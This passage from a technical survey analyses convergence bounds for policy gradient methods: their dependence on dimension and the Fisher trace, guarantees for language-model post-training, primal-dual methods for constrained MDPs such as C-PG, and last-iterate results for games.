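Tabular rates give no useful bound for continuous problems. The state of a robot arm with six joints consists of six angles and six speeds. Dividing each into ten cells gives 10¹² states, and dividing each into 100 cells gives 10²⁴. This refinement increases the bound for projected gradient ascent by a factor of at least 10¹², although the arm has not changed, and the bound goes to infinity as the cells shrink. Montenegro and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on constrained problems, which covers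 only softmax policies and has rates that depend on the number of states and actions.

*Matryoshka Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) notes that a non-uniform gradient inequality for softmax tables becomes vacuous as the number of states goes to infinity. The same happens with the slot machines, because √(2n) grows without bound. The paper proves global convergence for log-linear policies without a lower bound on the gradient, so it obtains no rate.

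A bound in terms of χ, L and V can remain finite when states and actions are continuous, as in linear-quadratic control, where χ has an explicit finite formula. The absence of |S| and |A| is therefore an advantage, provided one also shows that the three constants are moderate.

### The mismatch coefficient

With a uniform start, M can nearly reach its limit of |S|. Suppose the optimal policy goes to one goal state in a single step and stays there. At γ = 0.99, it spends at least 99% of its discounted time there, so M is at least 0.99|S|.

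For continuous states, the relevant dimension is the length of the state vector. Suppose each of k measurements ranges over an interval, and training starts from a uniform distribution over all combinations. If the optimal policy keeps every measurement within a tenth of its range, it occupies a fraction 10⁻ᵏ of the space, so M is at least 10ᵏ. For the arm's 12 measurements, M is at least 10¹². M would equal 1 if training started from the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, as Xiao notes, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the optimal policy.

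Agarwal and colleagues partly replace M for log-linear policies, which have one parameter per feature of a state and action. Their bound for a sampled variant of natural policy gradient contains a condition number κ, which compares how well the training distribution and the optimal policy's states cover the directions of feature space. A suitable starting distribution makes κ at most of order d, the number of features, and finding it requires only the features themselves. When the features represent Q exactly, the best policy of the run has an expected gap of at most

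(BW/(1−γ)) · √(2 log|A|/T) + √(4|A|κ·ε_stat/(1−γ)³),

where B bounds the length of the feature vectors, W bounds the length of the fitted weights, and ε_stat is the error from estimating Q with finitely many samples. In effect the theorem trades the number of states for the number of features. The number of actions returns in the second term, because the proof measures errors with actions drawn uniformly, while the optimal policy may always take one particular action.

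### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

V's dependence on dimension is easiest to see with Gaussian noise. If we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of m numbers, the gradient of the log-density has mean squared length m/σ². For GPOMDP, m is the number of action components, and for PGPE it is the number of policy parameters. Montenegro and colleagues combine this with their last-iterate theorem to obtain the following orders for the number of trajectories.

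| | Action noise (GPOMDP) | Parameter noise (PGPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness from the noise alone | χ⁴m² / (σ⁴(1−γ)⁵ε³) | χ⁴m² / (σ⁴(1−γ)⁴ε³) |
| Smooth environment and policy | χ⁴m / (σ²(1−γ)⁶ε³) | χ⁴m / (σ²(1−γ)⁵ε³) |

In the first row, m appears once through V and once through L, because only the noise smooths the return. In the second row, the environment and the policy make the return smooth, so m appears only through V.

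For a walking robot with six motors and 17 sensors, with γ = 0.99 and equal χ and σ, the PGPE and GPOMDP bounds in the second row are equal when the controller has 600 parameters. A linear controller has 102 parameters, so its PGPE bound is about a sixth of its GPOMDP bound. For a network with 10,000 parameters, the PGPE bound is about 17 times the GPOMDP bound.

The table omits how strongly the action reacts to a change of parameters, which also enters V under action noise. For the linear controller a = θs, the log-gradient with respect to θ has a mean squared length of m‖s‖²/σ². If the 17 sensor readings all have size about 1, then ‖s‖² is about 17 and the mean squared length is about 6 · 17/σ² = 102/σ². This matches the value for parameter noise, so V again depends on the number of parameters. Action noise keeps its advantage only if the length of the state vector stays bounded as the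 number of sensors grows.

Softmax tables do not have this problem. Whatever the number of states and actions, the gradient of log π(a|s) is never longer than √2.

### The trace of the Fisher matrix

The usual justification for applying these theorems to neural networks is that the policies are Fisher-non-degenerate. This condition involves two constants that limit each other: the lower bound μ_F on the eigenvalues of F(θ) and the upper bound G on ‖∇log π‖.

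The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for F(θ) it equals the average of ‖∇log π‖², which is at most G². The trace is also the sum of the d eigenvalues, where d is the number of parameters, and each is at least μ_F. Therefore dμ_F ≤ G², which gives

μ_F ≤ G²/d and χ = G/μ_F ≥ d/G.

With G = 10, a policy with 1,000 parameters has μ_F ≤ 0.1 and χ ≥ 100, and one with 10,000 parameters has μ_F ≤ 0.01 and χ ≥ 1,000. If χ grows tenfold, the factor χ⁴ in the last-iterate theorem grows 10,000-fold, and the factor χ³ in Cesani and colleagues' bound for LVR-PG grows 1,000-fold.

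A larger G would lower d/G, but it does not help. By the formulas of Cesani and colleagues, V is 4R²G²/(1−γ)³ and L is at least RG²/(1−γ)², where R bounds the rewards. So the powers of G cancel:

χ⁴LV ≥ 4R³d⁴ / (1−γ)⁵.

The bound on the number of trajectories thus grows at least as the fourth power of the number of parameters. For d = 1,000, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is at least 6 × 10²¹, excluding the logarithmic factor. The trace argument holds at each θ separately, so it still applies when the parameters are restricted to a smaller region.

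The inequality μ_F ≤ G²/d is an equality only if all eigenvalues are equal, and usually they are far from equal. If the readings of two sensors have similar magnitudes and a correlation of 0.99, F(θ) for a linear Gaussian policy that reads both has one eigenvalue about 200 times smaller than the other. For standard networks with a softmax output, μ_F is zero. The last layer multiplies a vector h by a weight matrix with one row per action. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If h has 4,096 entries, F(θ) has at least 4,096 zero eigenvalues at every θ, and the formula for χ gives infinity.

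We can repair this defect. The policy gradient is an average of multiples of ∇log π, so it has no component in the directions where F is zero. The smallest positive eigenvalue of F can then replace μ_F, and the number of positive eigenvalues replaces d in the trace argument. But the theorems need a lower bound on the smallest positive eigenvalue, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

None of this proves that large networks train slowly, because G/μ_F is a worst case over all directions the gradient could take. If the gradient lies mostly along directions with eigenvalues near 1, the constant at that θ is close to G, however many parameters there are. A proof for large networks would have to control the direction of the gradient during training, whereas the Fisher non-degeneracy assumption concerns every direction.

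The power χ⁴ is also unavoidable only for sufficiently large policies. The hard objective in Masiha and colleagues' lower bound for noisy gradients with ψ = 1 needs on the order of 1/ε parameters, so the construction does not apply to a policy with few parameters when ε is small.

### Wide networks

*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), part of an older line of work, instead finds that more parameters improve the guarantee. The proof keeps the parameters within a ball around their random starting values, where a very wide network is almost a linear function of its parameters. The error of this linear approximation shrinks like 1/√m, where m is now the width of the network. If the width and batch size are large enough, the expected return converges to the global optimum at a rate of 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of updates, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many updates.

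The two results are consistent because the 2019 proof does not use a lower bound on the eigenvalues of F. However, a network that stays this close to its starting point hardly changes its internal features, so the theorem only covers training with nearly fixed features.

### Language models and the quality of the starting policy

For a language model, we can treat a whole response as one action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ actions. Any bound proportional to |A| is then too large to be useful, but log|A| is only about 10,800.

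*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log|A| term with log C, where C measures how well the starting policy covers the optimal responses. Post-training uses rewards to improve a model already trained on a large body of text, so the starting policy is this base model instead of a uniform distribution. The response coverage C is the average over prompts of 1/π_base(optimal responses). If every update were the exact mirror-descent step, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales, the gap after t updates would be at most log C/(ηt). If roughly one of the base model's responses in six is optimal, C is about 6 and log C is about 1.8. For a uniform starting policy and a single optimal response, C equals |A|, which gives the log|A| term of natural policy gradient.

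Plain policy gradient has no such guarantee, even with exact gradients. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and a base model with C ≤ 6. In this problem, the probability of the optimal response falls to about exp(−1/√ε) while the return keeps rising, and the number of updates is then at least of order exp(1/√ε), both up to constants in the exponent. They call this coverage collapse. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent it, because the penalty must be weak enough for the policy to reach a gap of ε.

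Softmax policy gradient can lower the probability of the best response at first, even when there are only three responses. Suppose they earn 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities 0.17, 0.73 and 0.10, so the return is 0.827. The gradient raises the best response's parameter at a rate of 0.029 and the second-best's at 0.053. The second-best's parameter rises faster because the policy already favours that response, and the probability of the best one falls. The 5K²/t bound for bandits does not rule this out, because it assumes equal starting probabilities.

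The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyze penalizes distance from the most recent reference policy and moves the reference forward after every round of updates. Each round then approximates one mirror-descent step. For softmax policies that are linear in d frozen features of the base model, and rewards that are linear in the same features, a simplified version of PPO without clipping needs, up to logarithms, about

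CB³/ε³ gradient steps and CB³d/ε³ samples,

where B is now the largest feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector. Neither the number of prompts nor the number of responses appears. The number of gradient steps does not contain d, and the number of samples is proportional to it.

B can still depend on the number of responses. If every response has its own feature, and 10,000 phrasings of the answer earn a reward of 1, then B is 100 and B³ is a million. B stays small if equivalent phrasings share features. The guarantee therefore depends on the base model's features as well as its coverage. It doesn't apply to training that changes the features, as ordinary post-training of all the weights does.

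### Language models without a linear structure

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, avoid any assumption about features. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a response earns 1 if an automatic check accepts it and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt the return J is the success rate. Let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π over the model's correct responses and g⁻ the average over its incorrect ones. Then

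∇J = J(1−J)(g⁺ − g⁻).

If a perfect success rate is attainable, the gap is 1 − J, and rearranging gives gradient domination with ψ = 1, no slack and

χ(θ) = 1 / (J · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖).

On the slot machine, g⁺ − g⁻ is (1, −1), which gives the factor 1/(√2·p) found earlier. The formula is exact for a policy of any size and contains none of the four dimensions. It shows that training can stall when the success rate is near zero or when correct and incorrect responses pull the parameters in the same direction.

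Suk and Duan's convergence theorem tracks the odds of success, J/(1−J). It uses a sum over updates of the step length times the component of g⁺ − g⁻ along the step, counting only positive values. If the steps are short enough, raising the success rate from 10% to 99% requires a sum of at most 13.6, regardless of the number of parameters.

The limit on the step length does depend on size, because it is proportional to 1/(L₀ + 8G₀²), where G₀ bounds the gradient of the log-probability of a whole response and L₀ bounds how fast that gradient changes. The log-probability is a sum over word pieces, so G₀ can grow in proportion to the length of the response, and a response ten times as long may require steps 1/100 as long. Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which steps that are too long drive the success rate to zero, although every step points in a direction that should improve it. They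 tested their predictions about step sizes by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with GRPO on mathematics problems.

The theorem gives no rate in advance because it does not bound g⁺ − g⁻ from below. If the sum stays finite and the squared step lengths also have a finite sum, the success rate stays below 100% forever. For a real network, the only known way to find out how fast the sum grows is to measure it during training.

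## Convergence of the final policy under constraints

In the problems so far, the agent had a single return to maximize. Many real tasks also set limits. A self-driving car should arrive quickly but must avoid collisions, and in their 2026 paper on constrained problems Lu and colleagues mention a wireless network that should carry as much traffic as possible while keeping its connectivity above a target. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step produces one or more costs as well as a reward. The agent must

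maximize J(θ) subject to Cᵢ(θ) ≤ bᵢ for every i,

where Cᵢ(θ) is the expected discounted sum of cost i and bᵢ is its limit.

Lu and colleagues use the slot machine as their test problem, but require the agent to pull arm 2, which pays nothing, at least 70% of the time. The probability p of pulling arm 1 is therefore at most 0.3, and the best policy has p = 0.3. This policy is random, as the best policy under constraints generally is. A deterministic policy that meets the requirement must always pull arm 2, so it earns nothing.

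The usual approach is to attach a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit and form the Lagrangian

𝓛(θ, λ) = −J(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Cᵢ(θ) − bᵢ).

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of excess cost adds to 𝓛. The agent looks for the θ that minimizes the maximum of 𝓛 over λ. If a policy breaks a limit, a large enough λ makes 𝓛 arbitrarily large, so only policies within the limits can be solutions.

In the slot machine example, 𝓛 = −p + λ(p − 0.3). The best response is p = 1 if λ is below 1 and p = 0 if λ is above 1. At the correct multiplier, λ = 1, 𝓛 does not depend on p, so knowing the multiplier is not enough to find the optimal policy.

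### Why the policy keeps swinging

Primal-dual methods update θ (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable) in turn. The policy takes a gradient step that lowers 𝓛. Each multiplier then rises if the policy breaks its limit and otherwise falls, though never below zero. With one parameter θ, natural gradients and very small steps, the updates on the slot machine become

θ′ = 1 − λ and λ′ = p − 0.3.

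Along such a run, the quantity

½(λ − 1)² + log(1 + e^θ) − 0.3θ

never changes, because its derivative is (λ − 1)(p − 0.3) + (p − 0.3)(1 − λ) = 0. The run therefore circles the solution p = 0.3, λ = 1 on a closed curve and never gets closer to it. If it starts at the right policy, p = 0.3, but with λ = 0, then p swings between 0.03 and 0.77 and λ between 0 and 2, forever.

Over a full cycle, λ returns to its starting value, so the average of p − 0.3 is zero. A mixture policy, which draws one policy at random from the run, therefore pulls arm 1 exactly 30% of the time. The classical guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to this kind of mixture, which has a nearly optimal return and nearly respects the limits. Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD, a natural-gradient method that Ding and colleagues published in 2020, for 1,000 updates on this slot machine, and its policy kept oscillating.

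This guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of the policy, so a single deployment can violate a constraint by a wide margin. In the cycle above, an agent that draws the policy with p = 0.77 pulls arm 2 only 23% of the time instead of 70%.

### A penalty on the multipliers

Montenegro and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on constrained problems, stop the swinging by subtracting a penalty on large multipliers:

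𝓛_ω(θ, λ) = 𝓛(θ, λ) − (ω/2)‖λ‖², with ω > 0.

In the slot machine example, this changes the second equation to λ′ = p − 0.3 − ωλ, and the added term acts like friction. Near the solution, the swings shrink in proportion to exp(−ωt/2). With ω = 0.01, they take about 140 time units, or ten cycles, to halve.

The penalty also moves the solution. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is now λᵢ = (Cᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)⁺/ω, where x⁺ means the larger of x and 0. Substituting this into 𝓛_ω gives

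H_ω(θ) = −J(θ) + (1/2ω) · Σᵢ ((Cᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)⁺)².

So penalizing the multipliers amounts to a quadratic penalty on breaking the limits. On the slot machine, H_ω is smallest at p = 0.3 + ω, which breaks the limit by ω.

The algorithm, C-PG, alternates two updates:

1. Move θ against the gradient of 𝓛_ω, with step size η_θ.
2. Using the new policy, replace λ by λ + η_λ(C(θ) − b − ωλ), and set negative entries to zero.

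Both updates also project onto a bounded set if necessary. With exact gradients, Montenegro and colleagues choose η_λ = 1/ω. The old λ then cancels in the second update, so that update gives the best multiplier for the new policy. From then on, C-PG is ordinary gradient descent on H_ω, and the recursion for exact gradients applies. The smoothness constant of H_ω is of order 1/ω. With ψ = 1, the bound 2Lχ²/K therefore gives about 1/(ωε) updates. With ψ = 2, the number of updates is of order log(1/ε)/ω.

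### How far the penalty shifts the answer

Suppose the policy brings H_ω within ε of its minimum, and let λ* be the multipliers of the original problem, without the penalty. Montenegro and colleagues prove that, on average over runs, the return then falls short of the best permitted return by at most ε + (ω/2)‖λ*‖². They state a bound of 4ε + ω‖λ*‖ on the expected excess over each limit.

The ω‖λ*‖ term is exact on the slot machine, where λ* = 1. The 4ε term is too small because the proof leaves out a square in one inequality. For example, with ω = 0.01, the policy p = 0.311 is within ε = 0.00005 of the minimum of H_ω. The printed bound on the excess is 0.0102, but the actual excess is 0.011. Restoring the square changes the bound to √(2ωε) + ω‖λ*‖, which gives 0.011. The two bounds have the same order when ω is proportional to ε, so the rates below still hold.

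The guarantee on the constraints is stronger than the one for mixture policies in one respect. It bounds the average of (Cᵢ − bᵢ)⁺ over runs, so a run that ends well within a limit cannot offset another that ends over it.

To bring both errors down to order ε, ω must be proportional to ε, with a factor that depends on ‖λ*‖. If some policy stays a margin ξ below every limit, which is known as Slater's condition, then ‖λ*‖ is at most the difference between the constrained optimal return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. On the slot machine, p = 0 leaves a margin of 0.3 and returns 0.3 less than the constrained optimum, so the bound is 1, which equals ‖λ*‖. Tight limits can make λ* much larger. If ‖λ*‖ were 100, keeping (ω/2)‖λ*‖² below ε would require ω to be below ε/5,000.

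A user who cannot accept any excess over the limits can tighten them in advance. With ω = 0.01, a limit of 0.29 on the slot machine gives p = 0.30. In general, choosing how much to tighten requires an upper bound on ‖λ*‖, and tightening too much lowers the return.

### What C-PG assumes

The proof needs a saddle point, a pair (θ*, λ*) such that θ* minimizes 𝓛(θ, λ*) and λ* maximizes 𝓛(θ*, λ). Slater's condition guarantees one if the policy class contains every policy, but a restricted class may have none. Suppose each policy picks a single number x between 0 and 1, with return x² and cost x, and the cost may not exceed 0.5. The best return is 0.25, but no multiplier gives an upper bound on the return below 0.5, so there is no saddle point. A policy that could flip a fair coin between x = 0 and x = 1 would have an expected return of 0.5, which equals the bound.

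The second assumption is that 𝓛 satisfies gradient domination in θ with the same constants for every allowed λ. For fixed λ, −𝓛 is, up to a constant, the return for the combined reward r − Σλᵢcᵢ, so the assumption holds if the policy class satisfies gradient domination for every reward function. The inequality then also holds for H_ω. At any θ, the gradient of H_ω equals that of 𝓛_ω at the best multiplier for θ. Because H_ω is a maximum over multipliers, the minimum of 𝓛_ω with this multiplier fixed is no larger than the minimum of H_ω, so the gap of H_ω is at most the gap of 𝓛_ω.

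Montenegro and colleagues cite tabular softmax policies as a case with ψ = 1 and no slack, but the constant there depends on the policy and is unbounded. On the one-parameter constrained bandit, the ratio of gap to gradient is 1/p when λ < 1 and 1/(1−p) when λ > 1, so it is unbounded as p approaches 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The constraint helps by keeping the solution away from both extremes. The ratio is at most about 3.3 at p = 0.3, and it never exceeds about 38 on the cycle above.

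For Fisher-non-degenerate policies, the slack is also a problem because it depends on the multipliers. It is √ε_bias/(1−γ), where ε_bias measures how badly a linear fit misses the advantage function, now computed for the combined reward. Doubling the multipliers roughly doubles the cost part of the advantage and the part that the fit misses. The largest allowed multiplier is proportional to 1/ω. Unless the fit to the costs is perfect, a slack that is valid for every allowed multiplier also grows like 1/ω, but the theorem treats it as a constant. The multipliers may stay near λ* during a run, but the proof does not establish this.

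### Rates with sampled gradients

With sampled gradients, the choice η_λ = 1/ω is no longer safe, because it divides the noise in the cost estimates by ω. The multipliers have to move in smaller steps, so they lag behind the policy, and the proof has to track two errors at once:

- a, the expected gap between H_ω(θ) and its minimum;
- b, the expected difference between H_ω(θ) and 𝓛_ω(θ, λ), which is zero when λ is the best multiplier for θ.

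Both a and b are nonnegative, and the proof combines them in the potential a + cb, where the weight c is below 1/5. A policy step lowers a through gradient domination, but it uses the current multipliers instead of the best ones, which adds an error proportional to b. It also changes the best multipliers, which can raise b. A multiplier step shrinks b by the factor 1 − ωη_λ/2, apart from noise. This shrinkage outweighs the added error and the increase in b if the policy moves slowly enough compared with the multipliers, meaning that η_θ is at most a constant times ω²η_λ. The potential then satisfies the same recursion as the gap in the unconstrained last-iterate theorem, plus a noise term, so the guarantee again holds for the final policy.

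The table gives the resulting number of updates, up to constants. With sampled gradients a single trajectory per update is enough in theory.

| | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, fixed ω | ω⁻¹ε⁻¹ | ω⁻¹ log(1/ε) |
| Exact gradients, ω of order ε | ε⁻² | ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) |
| Sampled gradients, fixed ω | ω⁻³ε⁻³ log(1/ε) | ω⁻³ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) |
| Sampled gradients, ω of order ε | ε⁻⁶ log(1/ε) | ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) |

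(For exact gradients and ψ < 2, the theorem prints ε^(−2/ψ−1). Its proof gives ε^(−2/ψ+1), which matches the table.)

The factor ω⁻³ comes from the product LV in the unconstrained bound. Multipliers as large as 1/ω make the smoothness constant L grow like 1/ω and the variance V like 1/ω², so the product grows like 1/ω³. At ε = 0.01, the change from ε⁻³ to ε⁻⁶ is a factor of a million. Part of this increase may be an artefact of the method, since the best lower bound that Montenegro and colleagues quote, from Vaswani and colleagues (2022), is only of order ε⁻² and applies to finite problems with one constraint.

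The rates are dimension-free in the narrow sense of the previous section. They hold for any number of constraints and for both action noise and parameter noise.

### The C-PG experiments

Montenegro and colleagues tested two versions, C-PGAE with noise in the actions and C-PGPE with noise in the parameters. They report the results as learning curves over five runs.

The first test is a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent should reach the centre while avoiding a U-shaped wall. Landing on the wall costs 1, and the limit on the average cost of a trajectory is 0.2. The policy is a softmax table with 196 parameters. C-PGAE used 10 trajectories in each of 3,000 updates, or 30,000 in all. The baselines were NPG-PD and its regularized successor RPG-PD, which has a last-iterate guarantee. Both also estimate the value of every state and every state-action pair, which takes 245 more trajectories per update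 and brings their total to 765,000. C-PGAE solved the problem with fewer trajectories, mainly because it does not need these estimates, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of the penalty.

The second test is a linear-quadratic problem with two state variables and two action variables, where the reward depends on the state and the cost on the size of the actions. This time all methods had the same total budget of 600,000 trajectories. C-PGAE and C-PGPE made 6,000 updates of 100 trajectories each. The baselines were a version of NPG-PD for continuous problems and a regularized variant of it that Montenegro and colleagues built. They made 1,000 updates of 600 trajectories each, 500 of which went to estimating the value function. C-PG again needed fewer trajectories, but it ran on trajectories of 50 steps, while the baselines ran on a discounted version of the problem with γ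 = 0.98 and no fixed end. The baselines were also very sensitive to their settings. The limit on the cost is 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix.

A separate test on the linear-quadratic problem compared ω = 0, 0.0001 and 0.01 over a million trajectories each. The largest ω gave the largest excess over the limit and smaller multipliers, as the theory predicts.

The other experiments used ω = 0.0001, for which the theorem would require the policy's step size to be at most 10⁻⁸ times the multipliers' step size, up to a constant factor. In the grid test, the policy's step size was a tenth of the multipliers'. The theorem therefore does not explain why these runs worked.

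An average limit can hide rare disasters. A policy that costs 1,000 in one trajectory out of a hundred and nothing otherwise has an average cost of only 10. Montenegro and colleagues therefore also put limits on measures of risk, such as the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of trajectories. It equals the minimum over η of

η + E[(C − η)⁺]/0.05,

where C is now the cost of a single trajectory, so the algorithm can learn η alongside the policy. On a simulated swimmer, C-PGPE learned controllers with lower costs under risk limits than under an average limit, and the conditional value at risk gave the lowest. For C-PGAE, most of the differences were small. A limit on the mean plus half the variance of the cost produced cheap but poor swimmers, and on a simulated hopper it led to higher costs than a limit on the average. The convergence theorem does not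 cover risk limits in general, because the Lagrangian may then lose its smoothness or violate gradient domination.

### Other methods with a guarantee for the final policy

Ying, Ding and Lavaei published a last-iterate guarantee for constrained problems in 2022, followed by Gladin and colleagues and Ding and colleagues in 2023, Müller and colleagues in 2024, and Mondal and Aggarwal in 2026. Lu and colleagues have proposed two methods. The earlier one, in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), keeps the multipliers and adds a quadratic penalty for breaking the limits, which can remove the bias a penalty alone would leave. On the slot machine with penalty strength 100, the first round gives p = 0.31 and raises λ from 0 to 1, and the second gives p = 0.30 exactly. However, each round requires solving a full policy optimization problem.

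The table follows the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who count gradient evaluations. "Coverage" means that training must have a positive probability of starting in each state. The table omits logarithmic factors from entries that contain a power of ε.

| Method | Policies | Constraints | Rate | Coverage | Approximation and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | tabular | several | ε⁻² | yes | inner problem for each multiplier update |
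| Ying and colleagues | tabular | one | log(1/ε) | yes | inner problem for each multiplier update |
| Gladin and colleagues | tabular | several | log(1/ε) | yes | inner problem; only for very small ε |
| Ding and colleagues | tabular | one | ε⁻⁶ | yes | projection onto a restricted set of probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues | tabular | one | log(1/ε) | yes | constants may be unbounded |
| Ding and colleagues | log-linear | one | ε⁻⁶ | no | ε_bias at most of order ε⁸ |
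| Müller and colleagues | tabular | several | ε⁻¹⁰ | no | fixed horizon only |
| Montenegro and colleagues | tabular | several | ε⁻² | yes | constants may be unbounded |
| Montenegro and colleagues | general | several | ε⁻⁶ | yes | Fisher-non-degenerate |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | general | one | ε⁻⁴ | no | Fisher-non-degenerate; ε_bias at most of order ε⁶ |
| *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* | tabular | several | ε⁻⁶ | yes | inner problem |
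| *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* | log-linear | several | ε⁻⁶ | yes | ε_bias at most of order ε¹⁶ |
| Lu and colleagues | tabular | several | ε⁻³·⁵ | no | exact Q-functions |
| Lu and colleagues | log-linear | several | ε⁻³·⁵ | no | ε_bias at most of order ε⁴ |

The rates are not all comparable. The ε⁻⁶ rate for C-PG with general policies is for noisy gradients estimated from single trajectories, and with exact gradients C-PG needs only ε⁻². The ε⁻³·⁵ rate of Lu and colleagues assumes exact or very accurate Q-functions. The definition of ε_bias also varies. For compatible approximation it is a mean squared error, whereas Lu and colleagues bound the unsquared error of Q at the worst state and action. Requiring a squared error of at most ε⁸ is therefore about as strict in size as requiring an unsquared error of at most ε⁴.

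For problems with several constraints, Montenegro and colleagues list a nearly logarithmic number of iterations for the method of Ying and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues restrict that rate to problems with a single constraint.

### One policy step per multiplier step

Lu and colleagues criticize C-PG because its rate contains constants that may be unbounded and its analysis needs coverage. Their own method does without gradient domination. It adds an entropy bonus with weight τ, which makes the best policy for each λ unique. On the slot machine, that policy is

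p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

Without the bonus, p jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 1. With it, p changes smoothly, so some λ gives p = 0.3. But a small τ makes p very sensitive to λ. With τ = 0.01, raising λ from 1.008 to 1.009 lowers p from 0.31 to 0.29, so the method has to find λ very accurately.

Dual descent finds the multipliers λ by solving the regularized policy problem for their current values, measuring how far the solution is from the limits, and adjusting the multipliers. Lu and colleagues also use C-PG's quadratic penalty on the multipliers, with weight μ. When an inner loop of natural-gradient steps solves each policy problem accurately, the method needs about ε⁻² gradient evaluations, compared with ε⁻⁴ without the penalty.

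The inner loop is inconvenient in practice, and Lu and colleagues show that the method can do without it. The multipliers change little between updates, so the best policy also moves little, and a few steps from the previous policy are enough to keep up with it. With K policy steps per multiplier step and a good initial policy, the method needs about

ε^(−(2 + 3/2^K))

evaluations. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2 as K grows. If the initial policy is arbitrary, the proven rate for K = 1 is ε⁻⁵.

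The initial policy matters because the error shrinks quadratically only when it is already small. Let e be the largest error in the logarithm of any action probability. For K = 1, the next error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the square of e plus the effect of the change in the multipliers. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so e has to be below about 0.01, meaning that every action probability must be within about 1% of its target. Natural-gradient steps can reach such a policy at the start, and the number needed grows no faster than log(1/ε).

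At the end of the run, the method discards its current policy, fixes the last multipliers, and computes a new policy for them, again with about log(1/ε) natural-gradient steps. The guarantee applies to this single policy, so there is no need to store earlier policies or sample one at random. The only assumption about the task is Slater's condition.

The analysis for softmax tables requires the Q-value of every state-action pair. For large problems, Lu and colleagues use log-linear policies and fit Q at no more than d(d+1)/2 state-action pairs, where d is the number of features. They choose these pairs in advance from the features alone. To reach ε = 0.1, the features must represent every regularized Q-function to within about 0.0001, ignoring constants. The fitting loss must also be within about ε⁸, or 10⁻⁸, of its minimum. If the agent estimates Q from noisy simulations, the excess loss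 falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so one update could require on the order of 10⁸ samples. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation and large control tasks to future work.

In the slot-machine test, their method settled without oscillating. This test is easy for the method because one natural-gradient step with their step size solves a one-state problem exactly. They describe the final excess over the limit as zero, but with μ = 0.01 the update settles at about p = 0.31, so it has the same bias of about μ‖λ*‖ as C-PG.

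The experiments also used two small tasks, a cliff walk with 21 states and a treasure hunt with 25 states, to compare the new method with five earlier last-iterate methods, not including C-PG, over about 1,000 updates. The new method's gap and excess approached zero fastest. Training started from every state with equal probability, so the tests satisfy the coverage condition that the new theory removes. With τ = μ = 0.0001, the theorem suggests a multiplier step of order 10⁻¹⁰ and about 10¹⁴ updates, but the experiments used steps of at least 10⁻⁴ and 950 updates.

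### Games between two players

The constrained problem is a zero-sum game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the multipliers. Learning algorithms oscillate in it for the same reason they do in ordinary zero-sum games such as matching pennies. In that game, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time, since neither can then do better by changing strategy alone. Near this equilibrium, natural gradient steps on the players' softmax parameters θ and φ give approximately θ′ = φ and φ′ = −θ, so the parameters circle it. An entropy bonus with weight τ changes this to θ′ = φ − τθ and φ′ = −θ − τφ. With τ = 0.1, each cycle brings the parameters about 47% closer to the equilibrium.

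In games such as poker, the players also have hidden cards and make several decisions in a row, so a player's payoff is not a concave function of their own policy. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, nevertheless obtain gradient domination for two-player zero-sum games in which no player forgets what they once knew. They describe a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own actions, which makes the payoff concave. In the earlier task with two correct choices in a row, suppose the agent makes the first choice correctly with probability x and the second with probability y. The return xy is not concave in x and y, but it is linear in the sequence probabilities u = x and v = xy, because it equals v. As u approaches zero, small changes in v correspond to larger changes in y = v/u, because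 a choice that the player almost never reaches hardly affects the payoff.

Regularization plays the same role here as in constrained problems. Kalogiannis and Farina prove that the regularized payoff satisfies a proximal version of the PL condition, which suits regularized objectives and restricted strategies. They use it to show that alternating policy gradient converges in the last iterate to an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The result covers softmax policies, with plain or natural gradients, and policies given directly as tables of action probabilities. The numbers of updates and sampled trajectories are polynomial in 1/ε and in the natural parameters of the game.

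## Learning with noise and deploying a deterministic policy

Policy gradient methods need randomness to explore, but users often want the trained policy to be deterministic. A controller for a robot or a chemical plant is easier to test, and its decisions are easier to trace, if it always does the same thing in the same situation. A common compromise is to train with noise and switch it off before deployment.

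The last-iterate theorem then bounds the gap between the learned noisy policy and the best noisy policy, but the noisy policy is not the one deployed. Montenegro and colleagues proved the theorem as a step towards a guarantee for the noiseless policy. An older approach, Silver and colleagues' deterministic policy gradient (2014), follows the gradient of the noiseless policy directly. It is hard to analyze because it collects its data with a different, noisy policy, and its practical versions are very sensitive to their settings.

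### What switching off the noise can cost

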